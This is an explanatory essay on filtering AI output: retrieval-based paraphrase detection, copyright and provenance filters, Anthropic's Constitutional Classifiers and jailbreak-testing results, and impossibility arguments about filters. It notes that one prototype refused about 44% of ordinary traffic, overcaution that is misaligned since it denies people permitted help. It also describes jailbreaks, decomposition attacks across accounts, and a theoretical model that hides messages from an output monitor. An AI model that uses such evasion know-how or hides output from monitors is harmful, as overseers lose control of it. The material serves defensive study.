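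The best version used BM25, an ordinary search method that gives extra weight to rare words that two texts share. In one test it recognised 95.2% of paraphrases, against 75.4% for a neural network trained to compare meaning. Paraphrases presumably keep many names and technical terms, so shared words are good evidence of shared content. BM25 did worse on short texts, which contain too few of these words. It recognised less than a quarter of paraphrases when texts were only 20 words long, and its performance levelled off at around 50 words.

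Every additional stored output is another chance for a false match. Krishna and colleagues kept the false match rate at 1%, so a larger store led to more missed paraphrases rather than more false matches. When the store grew from 1 million to 15 million outputs, detection fell by one percentage point on the book texts and by 9.6 points on the Wikipedia texts.

At Krishna and colleagues' conservative figure of 5 million queries a day, a popular service would collect 15 million outputs in three days and about 1.8 billion in a year. Suppose the provider kept the threshold at which 1% of human-written texts falsely matched one of 15 million stored outputs, and each stored output had the same independent chance of matching. After a year, about 71% of human-written texts would falsely match at least one output (1 − 0.99¹²²). Real outputs repeat one another, so the true figure would be lower, but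 the provider would almost certainly have to raise the threshold and miss more paraphrases. A teacher could avoid many of the false matches by searching only outputs from the weeks when students were working on the assignment.

The provider also has to store every user's outputs. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's outputs would take up about 5 terabytes a month in 2023, which is cheap to store. Privacy is a bigger problem, because a search service reveals something about other people's conversations. They suggest giving only yes-or-no answers and limiting access to trusted users such as teachers. Restricting access would also make it harder for an adversary to keep revising a text until it no longer matched.

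A provider can't recognise text from another provider's model or from an open model that people run on their own computers. Repeated paraphrasing also makes text harder to detect. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites a 75% drop in detection accuracy, but notes that the text may have lost its original meaning by then.

### One sentence in both filters

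Suppose the reference list contains the sentence "The library closes at noon on Fridays and reopens on Monday morning." This sentence has eight runs of five words. The table compares it with five new sentences. The shared-word score is twice the number of words the two sentences share, divided by their total number of words.

| New sentence | Matching runs of five words | Shared-word score |
|---|---|---|
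| The library closes at noon on Fridays and reopens on Monday morning. | 8 | 100% |
| The library closes at midday on Fridays and reopens every Monday morning. | 0 | 83% |
| On Fridays the library shuts at midday, and it opens again on Monday morning. | 0 | 69% |
| The library closes at noon on Mondays and reopens on Friday morning. | 2 | 83% |
| The museum opens at ten on Sundays. | 0 | 32% |

A filter that blocks any matching run of text misses both rewordings, which give the same opening hours as the original, but blocks the sentence with the days swapped, which gives different hours. A shared-word threshold of 65% catches both rewordings but also flags the swapped-day sentence. No threshold on this score can separate that sentence from the light rewording, because both score 83%. A neural network that compares meaning might do better if it detected the swap.

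### Copyright, privacy and provenance

Whether the rewordings should count as copies depends on the filter's purpose. US copyright law generally protects an author's wording and not the facts, so a copyright filter should usually let a model report the library's hours in its own words, and matching by meaning would block too many such reports.

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces BloomScrub, a filter that finds quotations by looking up runs of 25 characters and joining overlapping matches. A language model then rewords any quotation over a set length, and the filter checks the text again. If a long quotation remains after several attempts, the system can refuse to answer.

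Without the filter, about 20% of answers contained a quotation of more than 100 characters from the listed news articles. BloomScrub removed nearly all of these. Quotations of more than 50 characters remained in 10.9% of answers for one collection and 5.6% for the other. Refusals then reduced both figures to zero. The model's score on questions about the articles' facts hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues had trained the model on these articles, so copying was probably more common than it would be in normal use.

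Some of the remaining "quotations" were only long names, such as "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which has 62 characters. A refusal triggered by such a name is in practice a false positive. BloomScrub's guarantee covers only word-for-word quotation, and Zhang and colleagues describe certified protection against non-literal copying as an open problem.

Long copies remain a concern. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering between 4.0% and 95.8% of a book almost word for word from four commercial models, although most of its experiments recovered 10% or less.

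Rewording a model's output doesn't make private information safe to reveal. A phone number is just as private in a new sentence, and it may be too short for a filter that checks for long matching passages to catch. A privacy filter therefore has to detect the information itself. Ippolito and colleagues were right that exact matching gives a false sense of privacy, though it can be useful against long quotations.

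Provenance tools look for the source of a text and can show several candidates for a person to check, so they can tolerate more false matches than a filter that blocks output. *OLMoTrace* (2025) finds word-for-word matches in trillions of tokens of training data in about 4.5 seconds on average. It needs access to that data, which many developers keep private.

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to find 100 likely sources, then ranks them by matching short runs of characters. It limits the search to exact copies and copies with changed names. Code that resembles its sources more loosely may combine many of them, so there may be no single original to find.

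Even an exact match doesn't prove that the model copied the matching document. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) removed every exact occurrence of 1,000 memorised sequences from a model's training data and retrained the model. The new model could still complete a significant fraction of them word for word. It may have learned them from near-copies that remained in the data, or the text may have been predictable.

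## Classifiers that screen AI output for dangerous content

A filter that matches known text can't stop an AI model from writing dangerous instructions in new words. Developers therefore also use classifiers, models trained on examples to recognise a whole category of content. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of one such system, Constitutional Classifiers, which it built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

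These classifiers make jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer despite its safeguards) much harder to find, though expert testers still find some. Two groups of researchers have argued that filters must fail, based on proofs that no filter can be perfect under certain assumptions. The proofs don't show how much work it takes to get past a real filter.

### A category instead of a list

A classifier scores each item and flags it if the score reaches a threshold. It doesn't compare items against a list, so it can flag something that doesn't closely resemble any of its training examples. A classifier can therefore find new abuse images, which PhotoDNA can't. In November, OpenAI (2026) published documentation for a classifier of this kind.

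As with list matching, an adversary can search for harmful material that the classifier passes, and a stricter threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. The adversary's access to the classifier also matters. Anthropic runs its classifiers on its own servers, so outsiders can normally test them only by sending prompts.

Other lessons from list matching don't carry over to classifiers. Each new entry on a reference list adds another chance of a false match, but more training examples may well reduce a classifier's errors. To evade a classifier, an adversary has to find a part of the category that the classifier hasn't learned, rather than get far enough away from particular entries. Mistakes are also harder to correct than on a list, where the developer can delete a bad entry, because retraining the classifier or moving its threshold can change its decisions on other material.

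### Training data from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about which kinds of content to allow and which to block. Anthropic's summary for general readers, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model without safety training writes requests of every kind the rules mention, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other software translates and paraphrases these texts or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. Harmless requests from contractors help the classifier learn what not to block.

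If a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new training data without waiting for real examples to add to a list. As with code clone detectors, though, training on known kinds of disguise may not help against unknown ones. Sharma and colleagues tested for this by keeping some kinds of attack out of the training data.

Chat services display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the output classifier estimates after every token the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The service stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and estimates of 0.05, 0.10, 0.62 and 0.20, the service stops at the third token, although the next estimate would have been low again. The decision therefore depends on the highest estimate so far, and the researchers trained the classifier partly on that maximum.

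The longer a harmless answer is, the more likely it is to contain a stray high estimate. A later version of the system reduces this problem by averaging the estimates over neighbouring tokens. In the example, an average over three tokens never rises above 0.31, so the answer would continue.

### Two systems and a public test

Sharma and colleagues report on two systems, and their best-known results are split between them. To have people test an early prototype by hand, Anthropic invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 were active. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most dangerous questions in a field. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

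However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that blocks this much will stop many attacks even if it is poor at recognising them. The test also showed that the service sometimes sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, a fault outside the classifier itself.

The second system covered only chemical weapons and was much more practical. It blocked over 95% of 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. It used 23.7% more compute and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or 19 conversations. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so it would affect students and chemists more than other users.

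The 95% blocking rate, like the 97% detection rate for patched DNA screening tools, is an average over attempts that researchers produced in bulk. A persistent attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the rate Anthropic gives, an attacker would have slightly better than even odds of getting a question answered within sixteen attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and one answer is far from a complete set of instructions, but a high blocking rate doesn't by itself show that a system will withstand a determined attacker.

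In Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours over seven days trying to get past its classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did by the end. One of the four found a universal jailbreak, and another found what Anthropic called a borderline case.

Anthropic points out that an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions, which is much slower and more difficult. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas normally it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and fix weaknesses. Both are good reasons to expect attacks to be harder in practice, but a real attacker can also take longer than a week and has no reason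 to tell Anthropic about a success.

### The 2026 successor

Further testing showed that a harmful answer could look harmless to a classifier that checked it without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This increased compute use by 50%.

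To reduce computation, the researchers added a first stage that checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a better classifier. A false alarm in the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal, so this stage can be quite sensitive. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while writing. For one open model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with an external classifier's.

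Apple's second image hash would have helped only if it failed on different images from the first. Cunningham and colleagues checked for similar independence between the probe and an external classifier. Their scores agreed less closely than those of two external classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone.

The table compares the final system with earlier stages of the work and with a rebuilt version of the 2025 design. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

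| System | Classifier computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Testers' queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and clear. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to computation. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but most of that drop did not come from the new design. The rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the final system reduced refusals by just under a third, and both intermediate systems refused less.

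The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the table suggests. At the 2025 design's rate, testers would find 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate for two stages without a probe, they would find one or none about half the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between tests. The three newer systems together had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries, which is better evidence that checking whole exchanges helps. However, the final system's lead over the other two could easily be due to chance.

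### How much effort an attack takes

No participant in Anthropic's programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system. However, Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, using substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

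The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compared two models released six months apart and found that the second took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak for certain malicious requests. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, the head of the institute's red team attributed the gains to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. Protection also varied between companies and kinds of harm, so a good result for biological weapons is weak evidence of protection against other requests.

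Evasion can also make the answers worse, just as it often stops redesigned proteins from working. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The large difference between the two suggests that attackers may find others that reduce accuracy less, as the researchers warn.

### Can a weaker filter check a stronger model?

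A filter that adds 1% to a model's computation has far less computing power than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) argues that this difference makes perfect filtering of prompts impossible. Its main argument has four premises.

Premise 1: The filter runs for much less time than the model.

The second premise is that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that are quick to lock but take a set amount of computing time to open, however many computers work on them at once.

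Premise 3: Harmless prompts vary so much that a locked message can pass for ordinary variation.

Premise 4: The model opens the message and follows the instruction inside.

Conclusion: No such filter can tell these harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Premise 1 is realistic, because developers want filters to be cheap. Premise 3 is also plausible for a service that accepts almost any text.

Premise 2 is a standard assumption in cryptography, though nobody has proved it. One well-known puzzle is to compute r^(2^t) mod n, the remainder after dividing r^(2^t) by n, where n is the product of two secret prime numbers. Without the primes, the only known method is to start with r and square t times in a row. For r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, the ten squarings, taking the remainder each time, give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ =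 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16, the same answer in far fewer steps. Real puzzles use much larger numbers, so the shortcut saves far more time.

Premise 4 is the weak one. Ball and colleagues prove that a model can behave this way by constructing one, but they accept that it may be contrived, and they don't show that a model trained for ordinary use would do the same. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography often look artificial until someone exploits them, and cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum network that took more than $60 million. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) gives this reply some support. It reports that researchers inspired by the theory got forbidden answers past the filters of several commercial models, so the difference in computing power is a practical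 weakness as well as a theoretical one. But the theorem doesn't establish Quanta's conclusion that "there's always going to be a way to break through", because it concerns a model built for the proof.

The theorem also covers only filters on prompts. If the model wrote its harmful answer in plain language, an output filter could still recognise it. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem for output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It requires a specially built model that hides messages in its output, and a standard of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), Villa, Kohno and colleagues object that the model and the standard are in effect communicating through a secret channel.

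That objection is serious if the theorem is meant to describe people who want weapons instructions, because the hidden message takes so long to unlock that no realistic user could read it either. The theorem better fits the danger of an untrustworthy model whose output has harmful consequences nobody can foresee. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain clients.

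*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a defence that doesn't depend on inspecting the output. It compares the probabilities that several models give to the same answer, and tends to reject an answer that only one of them was likely to write. Suppose three models give an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.001 and 0.001, and the user trusts any two of them. The probability of accepting the answer is the average of the two lowest values divided by the average of all three, which is 0.6%. If all three probabilities were equal, the method would always accept. After a set number of rejections, it gives no answer. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against hidden flaws in one model than against jailbreaks, because some jailbreaks work on many models.

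Neither of Ball and colleagues' theorems covers filters that use the model's internal state, as Anthropic's probe does. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that external filters miss much of the available information, and that an attack has already succeeded by the time they check a response. The second claim is too strong for dangerous text, because a filter can still block the text before it reaches the user. Access to the internal state also doesn't guarantee that a filter will work.

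### Can a filter judge by meaning?

The earlier paper *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes two arguments that don't depend on the filter being weaker than the model. One is about programs.

Premise 1: To judge a program by its meaning, a filter has to decide whether what the program does is acceptable.

Premise 2: By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this correctly for every program, if some behaviour is acceptable and some isn't.

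Conclusion: No filter can judge every program correctly by its meaning.

The argument is valid, and the same theorem rules out a perfect code clone detector. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real systems, whose memory and output length are limited. Even in theory, it rules out only a filter with neither misses nor false alarms. A filter could avoid all misses by blocking every program it can't verify, but it would also block many useful ones.

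Glukhov and colleagues also give a result that allows for limited length. A user may know a code that turns an innocent-looking output into a forbidden one, and the filter can't know which code that is. Such a code exists for any output, so a consistent filter would have to block everything or nothing. But the proof allows the code to be chosen to suit the output. A code that turned "good morning" into a page of instructions would have to contain those instructions, so the user wouldn't need the model. They accept that a real attacker usually has to choose a code without knowing what the model will write. They add that the strict result doesn't cover filters that check prompts and outputs together, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier.

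Their second argument is harder to answer, because it applies even to a filter that judges every output correctly.

Premise 1: Some harmful things consist entirely of harmless pieces.

Premise 2: A user can ask for the pieces in separate conversations.

Premise 3: The filter judges each conversation separately.

Premise 4: The user knows what to ask for and how to put the pieces together.

Conclusion: The user can obtain something harmful even though every single output is acceptable.

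The first two premises are clearly true. Premise 4 limits the argument a good deal, as Glukhov and colleagues recognise. Every forbidden text consists of letters, but a user who knew which letters to request, and in what order, would already have the text. The model contributes less when the user has to supply more of the plan. The argument therefore matters most for people who understand the whole task but lack some of its parts, and least for the novices who most worry Sharma and colleagues.

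Premise 3 describes a choice that the developer can change. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls and user monitoring, so citing their paper as proof that nothing can help would be a mistake.

### Monitoring users across conversations

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that looks for harmful patterns across a user's separate conversations. The monitor reduced misuse, but users who split up their requests could often still get past it. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that such monitors do well when they have the whole history. If several people pool answers from accounts that the company can't connect, each account shows only part of the plan. DNA companies face the same difficulty when a customer spreads an order across suppliers. Stronger identity checks help in both cases, but they make the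 service less accessible and less private.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes using similarity matching to find past requests that serve the same hidden goal, even if their wording has little in common. The paper presents this as a way to choose cases for closer examination, not as a complete defence, and warns that it would mean storing and searching sensitive conversations. It doesn't estimate how common such attacks are, because that would require private logs. A stricter alternative is to limit how much forbidden information a user can infer from all the answers together, but *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) shows that guaranteeing such a limit makes the model less useful.

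Anthropic now also uses Claude to assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction, added after each response, for the model to report whether the conversation involved a harmful request and how urgently a person should review it. The same model writes and assesses the response, so Ball and colleagues' first premise, that the filter is weaker than the model, doesn't apply. But whatever deceived the model during the conversation might still deceive it during the assessment.

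At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of those it considered high priority. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any misuse that the stronger classifier missed. A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking answers. It would flag 10,000 of every million harmless conversations, while the 2026 classifiers' refusal rate corresponds to about 500 per million. The 1% rate may be acceptable for deciding which conversations to examine further. Anthropic reports that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods had not identified.

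A classifier also has to be switched on to screen anything. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that its biological weapons classifiers had not covered those contractor chats, which took place over 11 months.
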